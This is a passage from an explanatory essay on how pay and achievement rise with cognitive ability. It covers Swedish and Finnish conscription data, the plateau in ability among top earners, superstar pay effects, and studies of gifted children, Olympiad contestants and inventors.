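Schmidt and Hunter also estimate that the SD of the dollar value of output is at least 40 per cent of the average salary. This is easy to confuse with the SD of output as a percentage of average output. In a job that pays $40,000, a worker one SD above average in performance produces at least $16,000 more a year than an average worker. If an average worker's output is worth $80,000, that $16,000 is 40 per cent of salary but only 20 per cent of output. The dollar figure is more useful to an employer. With a validity of 0.3, one more SD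 of ability is worth at least 0.3 × $16,000 = $4,800 a year, and with a validity of 0.51 it is worth at least about $8,200.

### Why pay may rise less than output

Performance studies compare workers in the same job, so their results are best compared with wage figures for people in similar jobs. In the 1979 youth survey, pay rose by 6 to 8 per cent per SD of ability, with schooling, family background, occupation and industry held constant. If output rises by 12 per cent per SD, the percentage gain in pay is half to two thirds of the percentage gain in output. It is about a third with the older validity estimate, and most of the output gain with the estimate from this century's data. This comparison excludes gains from moving into better-paid occupations.

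The comparison is rough because the survey's occupational categories are much broader than a single job, and its workers were under 30, when employers may not yet have learned who produces the most. Still, there are several reasons to expect pay to rise less than output within a firm.

One reason pay may not track output is that employers often cannot see what each person contributes. If five people design a product together, a manager may know the team did well without knowing who had the decisive idea, and will tend to pay people with similar qualifications similar amounts. Rival employers know even less, so an able worker may not get an offer that reflects her full output. Some skills are also useful only in one firm, and a worker who has them can't use a competing offer to claim their full value.

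The economist Robert Frank proposed another reason in his 1984 article *Are Workers Paid Their Marginal Products?* He argued that people care about their rank among their colleagues, and those who dislike being at the bottom can leave. A firm therefore has to pay its least productive workers somewhat more than they produce to keep them, and it can pay its most productive workers somewhat less than they produce because they value their high rank.

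Suppose three colleagues produce $80,000, $100,000 and $120,000 a year, and their firm pays them $90,000, $100,000 and $110,000. The most productive could earn $120,000 at a firm where everyone is as good as she is, but she may prefer to stay because she would only be average there. The firm pays out in total what the three produce, so competitors can't undercut it, yet pay differences within the firm are only half as large as differences in output.

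On Frank's account, average pay at a firm still matches average output. Pay compression therefore hides differences in output between colleagues but not between firms, so the wage gradient misses less of the return to ability if able people mostly work with other able people. For differences within a job, the estimates above suggest that wages understate the returns by a factor of up to about three. An understatement that large would matter a great deal to anyone using the wage gradient to value a modest improvement in ability, but knowing about it does not help with extrapolation beyond the human range.

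### Tools can narrow the differences between workers

The gradient also depends on the tools people use. *Equalizer or amplifier?*, by Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), compares AI with machines that change how much physical strength matters. A crane almost eliminates the difference between what a weak and a strong person can lift, while a hammer increases the difference in what they can do, because a strong person can swing it harder and for longer. In terms of the wage gradient, a tool shrinks proportional differences in output if it adds the same amount to everyone's output, leaves them unchanged if it multiplies everyone's output by the same factor, and widens them if it multiplies the output of the most able by a larger factor.

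Computers appear to have made productivity depend less on cognitive ability and more on education. Bigoni and colleagues describe a study by Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella of white people born in Britain between 1940 and 1984. In later generations, who worked more with computers, graduates became more productive relative to people who had only finished high school. But among people with the same education, the productivity gap shrank between the top and bottom thirds in cognitive ability, especially among graduates in non-routine and cognitive jobs. Lifetime earnings rose substantially for graduates in the bottom third and fell slightly for those in the other two thirds. The results fit the smaller American wage gradient of the 2000s. However, they come from one country, and computers may not have been the cause, because much else changed over those decades.

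Most early studies of generative AI also find that it helps weaker workers more. In the research that Bigoni and colleagues review, an AI assistant substantially raised the productivity of inexperienced customer-support agents but did little for others and sometimes slowed them down. A code-completion tool helped less able programmers most, and ChatGPT helped people with weaker professional writing skills most. In a study of chess learning, however, access to AI helped strong players more than weak ones. These studies mostly compare people by experience or by skill at the task, so they provide only indirect evidence about cognitive ability.

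Some of the narrowing may not last. In one experiment, students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better on practice exercises but worse in a later exam without it. The effect may also depend on how much time people have. Bigoni and colleagues expect AI to favour abler people when time is short, because asking good questions and checking the answers takes skill, and weaker people when they have as long as they need. They propose experiments to test this and call the evidence so far "fragmentary and inconclusive". Most of it concerns assistants that help a person with a task, and systems that carry out whole tasks could affect the differences between workers in other ways.

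The output gap between workers can shrink without intelligence becoming less valuable to production. Suppose two support agents resolve two and three problems an hour, and an AI assistant raises the slower agent to three without helping the faster one. A comparison of the two agents would then show no effect of ability on output. Yet the assistant raised their combined output by a fifth, from five problems an hour to six, by supplying some of the ability the slower agent lacked. The wage gradient can therefore fall either because ability has become less useful or because machines have made some of it cheap and plentiful, and wage data alone do not show which has happened.

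## Swedish conscripts: why the highest paid are not the highest scorers

The American surveys follow too few people to show how pay changes at the top of the ability range. Sweden has much better data because its military tested nearly every young man for decades, and researchers can link the scores to official records of later earnings. Kording and Marinescu cite one result from these records as evidence of decreasing returns: average ability stops rising among the highest earners. Yet another study based on the same tests found that pay rises faster at high levels of ability. Both findings can be correct, because the first is about the average ability of people at a given level of pay, and the second is about the pay of people at a given level of ability.

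### The tests and the tax records

Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, use test scores from Swedish military enlistment, which was compulsory for men, took two days and usually happened in the year they turned 18 or 19. The men in the study all took the same four 40-question tests, on synonyms, inductive reasoning, metal folding and technical comprehension. The military combined the results into a single mark from 1 to 9. The average is 5 and each step is half an SD wide, so a 7 corresponds to an IQ of about 115. Everyone more than 1.75 SDs above average, roughly the top 4 per cent, gets a 9.

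Each man also spent about 25 minutes with a psychologist, who judged, again on a scale from 1 to 9, how well he would cope with military service and, in the extreme case, war. Men who were persistent, sociable, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility got high ratings. Economists call these traits "noncognitive ability", although they admit that the traits involve some thinking too. A man could not escape service by doing badly on either measure, so he had little reason to fail on purpose.

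The income data come from government registers. *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution* uses registers that contain taxable income from work and capital, government transfers and wealth. Registers are especially useful for studying top earners because surveys typically miss people with very high incomes (Linköping University, 2023).

### Pay at each level of ability

Lindqvist and Vestman studied 14,703 men born between 1965 and 1974, mostly using their wages in 2006. One additional standard deviation of cognitive ability was associated with about 9 per cent higher wages, and one of noncognitive ability, as rated by a psychologist, with about 7 per cent. Both figures control for family background and the other ability. Without the control for noncognitive ability, the cognitive figure was 11 per cent. Among men with the same education and work experience, it was 5 per cent.

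The gradient is smaller than most of the American estimates. That fits Blau and Kahn's finding that the American labour market pays more for a given difference in skill.

Men with low noncognitive ratings were more likely to be unemployed and took longer to find work, while cognitive ability had more influence on earnings above the median. Among men with the same education, one more SD of cognitive ability went with about 6 per cent more pay in skilled jobs outside management, 4 per cent among managers and just over 1 per cent in unskilled jobs. The sample contained fewer than 1,000 managers, so the difference between them and other skilled workers may be due to chance.

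To see whether returns flatten, Lindqvist and Vestman let the wage line bend. Their fitted equation, with c for cognitive and n for noncognitive ability, both in SDs, was:

log wage = 0.087c + 0.014c² + 0.067n + 0.001n² + 0.014cn + other terms

For a man with average noncognitive ability, the positive coefficient on c² means that each additional SD of cognitive ability is worth more than the one before. One more SD goes with less than 5 per cent more pay at 1.5 SDs below average, 9 per cent more at the average and 14 per cent more at 1.5 SDs above. Neal and Johnson could not tell from 3,000 Americans whether the return rises or falls with ability. In the Swedish data the coefficient is seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The last term means that cognitive ability is worth more to men who also have high noncognitive ability.

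Part of the bend could come from the scale, since Lindqvist and Vestman acknowledge that the shape of the wage line depends on fitting the scores to a normal distribution. If they had spaced the high scores further apart, the line would be straighter. But people who claim that returns decrease also use this usual scale, and Swedish wages show no sign of decreasing returns on it.

### Ability at each level of pay

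Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, sorted 59,387 men by wage and calculated the average test score at each wage level. According to Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post that quotes the article at length, they averaged each man's wages over eleven years centred on age 40. This removes most of the effect of a single good or bad year.

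Across most of the pay scale, better-paid men had clearly higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year, average scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the population mean. The top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them, even though, according to Linköping University, they earned twice as much as the top 2 to 3 per cent. Ability also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though less sharply.

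Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to family background and luck. Sons of rich or well-connected parents have easier access to the best-paid jobs, and an early lucky break can lead to further opportunities that widen the pay gap between people of equal ability. The researchers were mainly interested in inequality and whether top earners deserve their pay, so average ability at each wage is the right figure for their purpose. They found no evidence that men with extraordinary wages had more cognitive ability than men who earned half as much. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the study covers only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills.

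### Why the two directions differ

Keuschnigg and colleagues report the average ability of people at each level of pay, but measuring returns to intelligence requires the average pay of people at each level of ability. Average ability can level off among the highest paid even if average pay keeps rising with ability.

Suppose a country has 10,000 workers and three kinds of job, which pay €40,000, €80,000 and €400,000 a year. Workers with higher scores are more likely to get out of the €40,000 jobs. The chance is 1 per cent for those one SD below average, 4 per cent for those at the average, 16 per cent at one SD above and 40 per cent at two SDs above. Of those who get out, a random tenth earn €400,000, whatever their score, and the rest earn €80,000.

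| Score (SDs from average) | Workers | On €40,000 | On €80,000 | On €400,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3,000 | 2,970 | 27 | 3 | €40,720 |
| 0 | 4,500 | 4,320 | 162 | 18 | €42,880 |
| +1 | 2,000 | 1,680 | 288 | 32 | €51,520 |
| +2 | 500 | 300 | 180 | 20 | €68,800 |
| Average score | 0 | −0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 | |

The bottom row has a plateau much like the Swedish one. Workers on €400,000 have the same average score as workers on €80,000, just under one SD above the mean. But the last column shows that pay keeps rising with ability, by 5 per cent for the first step, 20 per cent for the second and 34 per cent for the third. The plateau arises because there are nine times as many average scorers as workers at +2. Few average scorers get a very well-paid job, but they and the workers at +1 still hold most of the top jobs.

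A slight fall in average score among the very highest paid is just as easy to produce. If ten more €400,000 jobs go to people picked at random from the whole workforce, the average score in those jobs drops to 0.83. Average pay goes up by about €350 in every ability group, so it still rises with ability.

The example contradicts the blogger persistentruminator's argument for diminishing returns, because average scores do not rise at the top of the pay scale even though ability has a strong effect on pay. Among people who have left the €40,000 jobs, ability has no further effect, and they average €112,000 whatever their score. In this country, ability raises pay only by getting people into the better jobs.

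### Which kinds of luck flatten the curve

The example depends on a particular kind of luck, which gives a few people enormous gains. Ordinary luck would not produce a plateau. Economists often assume that log wages are the sum of an ability component and luck, both with normal distributions. In that case average ability at each wage is a straight line:

average ability, in SDs = correlation × log wage, in SDs above the mean

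Under the simple model with a correlation of 0.4, the top 1 per cent of earners would score 1.07 SDs above average and the next 2 per cent would score 0.83 SDs above. The Swedish study has nearly 600 men in the top 1 per cent, enough to detect a gap of that size easily. Those men instead scored slightly lower than the next 2 per cent, so the model does not fit high pay in the Swedish data.

The difference is how quickly large strokes of luck become rare. On a normal curve, luck of more than 2 SDs is 7 times rarer than luck of more than 1 SD, and luck of more than 4 SDs is over 40 times rarer than luck of more than 3. The higher the wage, the less likely someone got it through luck alone, so average ability keeps rising with pay.

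Very high incomes usually follow a different pattern, a power law, in which each doubling of income cuts the number of people who earn more than that by about the same factor. Suppose each extra SD of ability raises pay by 16 per cent, and luck varies so that, among workers of equal ability, doubling a high pay threshold always cuts the number above it to an eighth. A worker one SD above average is then 1.16³ = 1.56 times as likely as an average worker to earn more than €200,000, and the ratio is the same for €400,000 and €800,000. The mix of abilities is therefore the same above each threshold, so average ability does not rise with pay at these levels, even though each SD of ability still adds 16 per cent to pay for top earners, as it does for everyone else.

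In the example with three kinds of job, ability made no difference to pay among the well paid. The curve is still flat here, even though ability has its full effect on pay at every level. So the plateau does not show that ability has stopped affecting pay among people who already earn a lot. However, the average levels off at only about 0.45 SDs with these numbers, so something else must raise it to one SD in Sweden. Part of the explanation may be that medicine, law and similar professions require good grades for entry.

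Early luck can also make later success more likely. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, modelled agents whose chance of success in each trial depends on both their skill and the results of their earlier trials. When earlier results have no effect, the agents with the most successes are the most skilled. When the effect is strong, the agents at the very top are on average less skilled than those somewhat below them. Highly skilled agents succeed often anyway, so an early success helps them little, while moderately skilled agents are far more numerous and some of them have a long lucky run. Careers may work similarly if a first good job leads to the next.

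Such a reversal can occur without feedback. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that average skill among the survivors of repeated selection can rise at first and later fall, even when performance is just skill plus noise.

Comparisons among high earners can also hide a real effect of ability. A man with an average score who earns €100,000 probably has some other advantage, such as unusual persistence or a well-connected family, while a man with a very high score could reach the same salary without it. Among the well paid, lower scorers will therefore tend to have more of these other advantages.

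### No plateau in Finland

Finland also had compulsory service and tested its conscripts, so it offers a good check on the Swedish result. In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the Swedish analysis on Finnish men born between 1962 and 1974, using their average earnings from ages 35 to 45. His strictest sample has 336,000 men, almost six times as many as the Swedish study. His earnings figures include business income as well as wages.

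Among the bottom 90 per cent of earners, Sweden and Finland look very similar, with average ability roughly flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and then rising. Near the 90th percentile, average ability levels off in Sweden but keeps rising in Finland. The share of men with the highest test mark reaches 29 per cent among the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners. In Sweden, according to Terviö, that share is flat above the 90th percentile and falls steeply above the 97th.

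Terviö also calculated average earnings at each level of ability. When earnings are measured in percentiles, they rise in almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of test scores and slightly more steeply above that. The steepening is clearer when earnings are measured in euros. Among men in the top 1 per cent of cognitive scores, 11 per cent of annual wages were in the top 1 per cent for the whole country. Mid-career men in general are also over-represented at that wage level, but by far less than a factor of eleven.

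Terviö describes the relation between test scores and earnings as stronger near the top. This is true per percentile, but percentiles are not equal steps of ability. The 98th and 99th percentiles are about 0.27 SDs apart, while the 50th and 51st are only 0.025 SDs apart, so even a straight-line relation looks steeper at the top when plotted in percentiles. In Terviö's Finnish data, men at the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings and in the top 1 per cent have average test scores at the 60th, 68th and 80th percentiles. Two normal distributions with a correlation of 0.42 would give the 60th, 66th and 80th. The upper part of the Finnish curve is close to what a constant wage gradient and ordinary luck would produce. It is good evidence against a plateau in Finland but weak evidence that returns increase.

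The Finnish statistical office had replaced every wage in the top 1 per cent with the median of that group. Terviö therefore cannot show whether ability falls off among the very highest earners, as Denrell and Liu's model allows. But this replacement cannot explain why the countries differ between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Terviö expects that, if anything, it makes the Finnish curve look flatter than it is.

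He considers several other explanations. High earners may have taken more of their income as capital gains in one country than in the other. Future high earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. The Swedish data cover 94 per cent of native-born men and the Finnish data only 80 per cent, but the men missing in Finland are mostly low earners. The two labour markets may also really work differently, though he cannot think of a mechanism. He concludes that the reason "remains a mystery".

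The treatment of capital income seems the most promising explanation to investigate because it mainly affects people with high incomes. If the most able high earners are more often founders or partners who take profits instead of salaries, wage records would understate what they earn and make average ability at the top look flatter than it is. Terviö found that leaving out business income made little difference in Finland, but that test does not cover gains in the value of a company. The disagreement remains unresolved, so the plateau in Swedish wages may not hold for high earners in general.

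### Chief executives

Chief executives are among the highest earners, and researchers have studied their conscription scores in more detail than those of any other highly paid group. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) combines records on nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies with their cognitive scores, noncognitive ratings and height at 18. The comparison group is large; the 2015 version of the paper covers more than a million men.

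Roberto (2015), summarising that version, reports that the heads of large companies scored in the top 17 per cent on the aptitude tests and were not significantly cleverer than doctors or lawyers. That cutoff is about 0.95 SDs above average, very close to where Keuschnigg and colleagues found the plateau. The executives differed most from other skilled professionals in noncognitive ability. On the three traits combined, the median head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population.

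The heads of large companies were much further above average in pay than in traits. In their 2014 working paper, Adams and colleagues place these executives in the top 0.2 per cent for pay, and they attribute less than a quarter of the pay gap between them and the population to the three traits. For every head of a large company, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of traits than the median head but did not become one during the seven years of the study, so these traits alone cannot explain who gets the job. There are few large companies, however, so most people with the right traits would miss out even if boards chose only on merit.

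Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the cleverest workers may not think executive pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. If so, the average ability of executives is weak evidence of how much greater ability would add to their work, because the people who could have shown this chose other careers.

Adams and colleagues also looked at pay among the executives. Those with higher trait values earned more, and the relation was roughly linear, with no levelling off. The correlation was fairly low, so most of the differences in their pay had other causes. The result suggests that ability makes a difference even among top earners, but the summary figures combine cognitive ability with the other traits, so the contribution of each is unclear.

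### Why small differences can bring large differences in pay

So far, luck and background have been the main explanations for very high pay. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed another, now called the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to very large differences in earnings. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives two conditions for it. One person's work must be able to reach a large market, and more work of lower quality must be a poor substitute for the best work.

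Popular musicians meet both conditions. A recording can reach any number of listeners, and someone who wants to hear the best singer gains little from two slightly worse ones. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60 to $70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other very popular artists earned $5 to $25 million. Few people would say that she is three to ten times as good. A plumber can work in only one house at a time, so a slightly better plumber can earn only slightly more. In American wage statistics, an actor at the 90th percentile of actors' pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

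In 2008 Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied similar reasoning to chief executives. In their model, a better executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so the same difference in talent is worth more at a larger company. Suppose one candidate would make a company 0.1 per cent more valuable than the next best candidate would. That difference is worth €100,000 at a company valued at €100 million, and €100 million at one valued at €100 billion. The largest companies therefore outbid the others for the best candidates, and pay can differ greatly between executives of almost equal ability. This may help explain why the heads of large Swedish companies had moderately high scores and extremely high pay.

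Leading AI researchers may now be in the same position. According to Epoch AI, the best-known researchers at the leading companies earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues and perhaps hundreds of times as much as a postdoctoral researcher. These figures are rough and come partly from news reports. The market is large, since ChatGPT alone has almost a billion users and an improvement to the underlying model reaches all of them.

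Hiring more researchers is also a poor substitute for hiring better ones in this work, because computing power limits the number of experiments. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets useful insights from two. Hiring a second very good researcher adds little, because they tend to find the same two insights. The company will pay a great deal for the third insight even though the difference in skill is modest.

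Other things raise these salaries too. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay enormous sums for a small advantage, and Epoch AI notes that this could push pay well above what the work is worth to society. Nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, so these influences are hard to separate.

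A hundredfold difference in pay therefore does not mean that one researcher is a hundred times as good as another. Epoch AI concludes that simulating the best researchers instead of average ones could speed up research by much less than the pay gap suggests. But a modest difference in skill can still be very valuable when a billion people use the result. Returns to ability are high in such jobs because the market is large, and the same ability would be worth much less in a smaller one.

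The superstar effect could also explain the Swedish plateau without relying on luck. If very small differences in skill decide who gets the best-paid jobs, a test with only nine possible scores will not detect them. The deciding skills may also be ones the test does not cover, such as judgement about people or knowledge of an industry. In either case, average scores would be flat among the highest earners even though companies were paying for real differences in performance.

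The plateau means that, in Sweden, a salary of €200,000 is no better evidence of a high score than a salary of €80,000. It does not show that higher ability adds less to pay at the top. The two studies that calculated pay at each level of ability, one in each country, found no flattening, but neither measured pay separately for people of exceptional ability. The main Swedish scale gives the same mark to everyone with an IQ above about 126, and Terviö's highest group contains everyone above about 135.

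## Exceptionally high scorers: whether returns stop at the top of the human range

The Nordic conscription tests can't distinguish between men at the very top of the ability range. To find out whether more ability still brings more success at that level, researchers have to identify exceptional scorers when they are young and follow their careers. Many people expect additional ability to make no difference above some threshold, often put at an IQ of 120. Chollet's comparison of people with IQs of 130 and 170 is a version of this idea.

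### Terman's gifted children

In 1921 and 1922 the psychologist Lewis Terman searched California's schools for children who scored 140 or more on the Stanford-Binet IQ test, roughly the top 0.5 per cent. He found 856 boys and 672 girls. Researchers surveyed the group every five to ten years until 1991 and lost touch with fewer than 10 per cent of its members.

Terman concluded, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Fate of Child Prodigies*, that gifted children generally became healthy, well-adjusted and highly successful adults. In their 1947 report on the group, Terman and his colleague Melita Oden added that intellect and achievement were far from perfectly correlated. This means that achievement varied among people with similar scores, but it doesn't show how much the average member of the group gained from a higher score.

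The study is also known for two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman tested and rejected because their scores were too low. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, while nobody in Terman's group won a Nobel. Since the early 1990s, critics have cited this to argue that very high IQ scores mean little. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, instead attribute Terman's failure to select any future laureates to the rarity of the prize and the high cutoff.

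A sample of 1,528 high scorers could easily contain no Nobel laureates even if ability matters enormously. As a rough calculation, suppose one person in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science, and every winner comes from the top 0.5 per cent of the ability range. Each person in that top group then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning, so a sample of this size would contain 0.3 winners on average, and about three times in four it would contain none. An IQ cutoff of 140 would also exclude some children whose true level is above it, because test scores are noisy. If the measurement error has an SD of 5 points, a child whose true level is 142 will score below 140 about one time in three.

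Gwern, an independent researcher, makes a similar argument about former pupils of Hunter College Elementary School, a New York school for gifted children. They did well in education and income, but none achieved anything comparable to winning a Nobel Prize. The school selected its pupils very young, and early scores predict adult ability imperfectly. If childhood and adult IQ scores have a correlation of 0.7, children who average 150 will average 135 as adults. A small group of such people should contain few or no famous scientists.

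### Lifetime earnings within Terman's group

Earnings are more informative than prizes because nearly every man in the group had earnings. Gensowski (2014), in *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings*, reconstructed earnings from age 18 to 75 for 595 of the men and 422 of the women. The men earned $3.39 million on average, in 2010 dollars. Among men with the same level of education and similar personalities and family backgrounds, one more SD of IQ within the group (10.9 points) was associated with about $160,000 more in lifetime earnings, or nearly 5 per cent. The estimates for men with and without a postgraduate degree were almost the same. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the combined estimate for all the men was.

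The direct effect corresponds to 6 or 7 per cent higher earnings for 15 more IQ points. The University of Copenhagen (2018), summarising the version published that year, puts the gain at about $200,000 for 10 points, which is 8 or 9 per cent for 15. Both figures are close to the Swedish estimates for ordinary conscripts and below most of the American estimates, so the Terman data show no sign that pay stops rising at an IQ of 140. The data are too imprecise to show whether pay rises more slowly above that level than below it.

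Terman's scoring method is a further difficulty. His test calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age, whereas modern tests fit ranks to a normal curve. On a normal curve, people above 140 would average about 145, with an SD of only 4 or 5 points. Gensowski's men averaged 149.4, with an SD of 10.9. Keating (1975) suspects that Terman missed many children who would have scored between 140 and 150, and the old scoring method probably also stretched the top of the scale. If the men's scores were really as close together as the normal curve implies, the same $160,000 would correspond to about 16 per cent per population SD. The gradient at the top therefore varies by a factor of more than two depending on how the scores are spaced.

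Limits on recorded earnings can hide returns in the same way as limits on test scores. Gensowski cut earnings off at the 97th percentile so that a few fortunes would not drive her results, but ability may make such fortunes more likely. Terman men with a bachelor's degree earned 11.4 per cent more than those who had only finished high school, but the difference fell to 8.6 per cent when she applied the 1950 census's ceiling on reported earnings.

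The personality results received more attention. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that, in the version published that year, men who were one SD more conscientious earned $567,000 more over their lives, or 16.7 per cent of average lifetime earnings, and men who were one SD more extraverted earned $490,100 more. These figures don't show that personality matters more than intelligence, because Terman selected children by IQ and not by personality. An SD of IQ in his group therefore covers only a small part of the human range, while an SD of conscientiousness covers about as much as it would in any other group.

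Among the women, higher IQ made almost no difference to their own earnings. Only about half were firmly attached to the labour force. For those with a postgraduate degree, one more SD of IQ was associated with about $475,000 less in family earnings, because the higher-IQ women had less income from husbands. These women's abilities were surely as useful as the men's, but their earnings mostly reflect which careers were open to them and whom they married.

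### Harder tests for the top 1 per cent

An ordinary school test can't show who is the most able in a group like Terman's. If a child in the top 1 per cent and a child in the top 0.01 per cent both answer nearly every question correctly, their scores will be almost the same, however much their abilities differ. A researcher who compares their careers will find that scores predict nothing at the top, and may wrongly conclude that ability above some threshold has no further value, because the test was too easy to measure the difference.

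The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, avoids this problem by giving the SAT, a test meant for much older students, to children of about 13. Few children of that age come near the maximum, so their scores spread out. In *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski (2016) argues that such tests are necessary because the top 1 per cent covers more than a third of the whole ability range, from an IQ of about 137 to over 200. That range overstates how much most of these people differ. On a normal curve, half of the top 1 per cent lies between 135 and 139, and the average person in its highest quarter is about 11 points above the average person in its lowest.

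Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that a fair test of the threshold idea also needs a large sample, a follow-up long enough for people to become experts, and a measure of achievements that are rare or have no low upper limit. Almost everyone in the top 1 per cent can finish college, so counting college degrees would make the participants look equal, whereas counting patents would not. They write that in studies that meet these conditions, differences within the top 1 per cent clearly matter and the apparent threshold disappears.

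In the precocious-youth study, participants in the highest quarter of the top 1 per cent were more likely than those in the lowest quarter to earn doctorates, publish research, obtain patents, win tenure at leading universities and have high incomes. Participants at about the 1 in 10,000 level were roughly four times as likely to hold a patent as those in the lowest quarter. On a normal curve these groups are about 1.5 SDs apart, so the chance multiplied by about 2.5 for each SD. Some of these differences may come from the attention children receive once they are identified as talented, and the abler participants may also have been keener on science.

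### A threshold in the wider population

Groups of gifted children can't show whether ability stops mattering above an IQ of 120, since everyone in them is above that level. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for a threshold in the two American youth surveys, the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and the British Cohort Study, which together follow 48,558 people, some since 1957. They tested whether a straight line or a curve that could flatten or turn down better described how ability in youth relates to later education, work, health and social life.

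In the surveys, each outcome either rose fairly steadily with ability or had practically no relation to it. The few thresholds that appeared did not recur from one survey to another, and including any one of them raised the share of variation the statistical model explained by less than one percentage point.

That last figure is weak evidence against a threshold, because even a complete stop in returns would add little to the variation explained. Suppose pay rises steadily with ability up to an IQ of 120 and then stops rising, and that ability explains 9 per cent of the variation in pay. A model with the correct threshold would explain only about a quarter of a percentage point more of that variation than a straight line, because only 9 people in 100 score above 120. But a sample of 5,000 people would normally be large enough to detect the bend, so it should appear in survey after survey.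 The thresholds' failure to recur is better evidence against them.

The surveys still provide little evidence about people with IQs far above 120. The AFQT's ceiling is too low for the first American youth survey to show a plateau that began at 130. Evidence at that level has to come from groups like the precocious youth, or from competitions hard enough to distinguish among extremely able people.

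### Olympiad contestants

Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad, all under 20 and not yet at university. They attempt six problems worth seven points each, and the average score is 16 out of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) follows all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and records their later doctorates, publications and prizes in mathematics.

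Among contestants from the same country and year, those who scored one point higher had on average 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. The standard deviation of scores was 11 points, so contestants who scored one standard deviation higher had about 33 per cent more publications and 60 per cent more citations. They were also 11 percentage points more likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, which 22 per cent of all the contestants did. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

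Most contestants never became mathematicians, so the results for publications partly reflect who entered the field. Among people with mathematics doctorates, Agarwal and Gaule found that gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. The ratio is uncertain because only about nine contestants in the whole study won the medal. It also reflects only early success, since the medal can go only to people aged 40 or under.

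Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, reduced both problems by counting the winners of 126 prizes across science, mathematics and engineering. One in 56 International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists had won such a prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 people with an undergraduate degree from Caltech. Silver medallists are already far better at mathematics than almost anyone else, so if extra ability stopped helping above an ordinary level of giftedness, that would not explain why gold medallists win these prizes so much more often. Two of the four new Fields medallists in July 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, were former Olympiad gold medallists, according to the Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026).

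Unlike research problems, Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants must find them alone within hours. The score also reflects training, so Agarwal and Gaule treat it as a measure of teenage problem-solving ability, whether innate or practised. A medal may also help contestants get into good universities.

Even people with this ability need support to produce research. Contestants from low-income countries published 34 per cent less than contestants from rich countries with the same score and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Some may have chosen better-paid work, and others may have lacked access to good universities or money for further study.

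### Finnish inventors

*The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked Finnish conscription tests to European Patent Office records. The sample contains about 350,000 men, of whom 4,754 became inventors. The study used the visuospatial part of the test, which measures reasoning with shapes and patterns, because schooling appears to affect it less than the others.

Men at the extreme top of the test were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men in the middle. The chance rose more and more steeply towards the top when plotted against percentiles. Percentiles exaggerate such a curve, as they do in Terviö's data, but some of the steepening remains when they are converted to SDs. With parents' income, education and status held constant, the chance rose by about 1.3 percentage points per SD between the fourth decile and the 91st to 95th percentiles,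 and by about 1.9 points per SD from there to the top 5 per cent.

Unmeasured family advantages could have produced part of this relation, so Aghion and colleagues compared brothers born no more than three years apart, who share parents and most of their upbringing. Among these brothers, being in the top 5 per cent of scores still raised the chance of inventing by 3.2 percentage points relative to the fourth decile, compared with 3.5 points when they ignored family ties. Other differences between brothers, such as in health or interests, could still contribute, but family background probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

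Yet test scores explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in who becomes an inventor, a correlation Agarwal and Gaule rightly call relatively weak. Only 1 man in 75 invented anything, so most high scorers did not, and the scores could not have reliably identified the inventors. The chance of inventing can still rise fivefold across the range of scores.

### Pay compared with invention and research

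The table lists the slopes from these studies. In the calculation for the Finnish men, "extreme top" is taken to mean the top 1 per cent, who average 2.7 SDs above the mean.

| People | Outcome | Approximate rise per SD |
|---|---|---|
| Terman's men | Lifetime earnings | 6 to 9 per cent |
| Precocious youth | Chance of holding a patent | 150 per cent |
| Finnish men | Chance of becoming an inventor | 90 per cent |
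| Olympiad contestants | Mathematics publications | 33 per cent |
| Olympiad contestants | Mathematics citations | 60 per cent |

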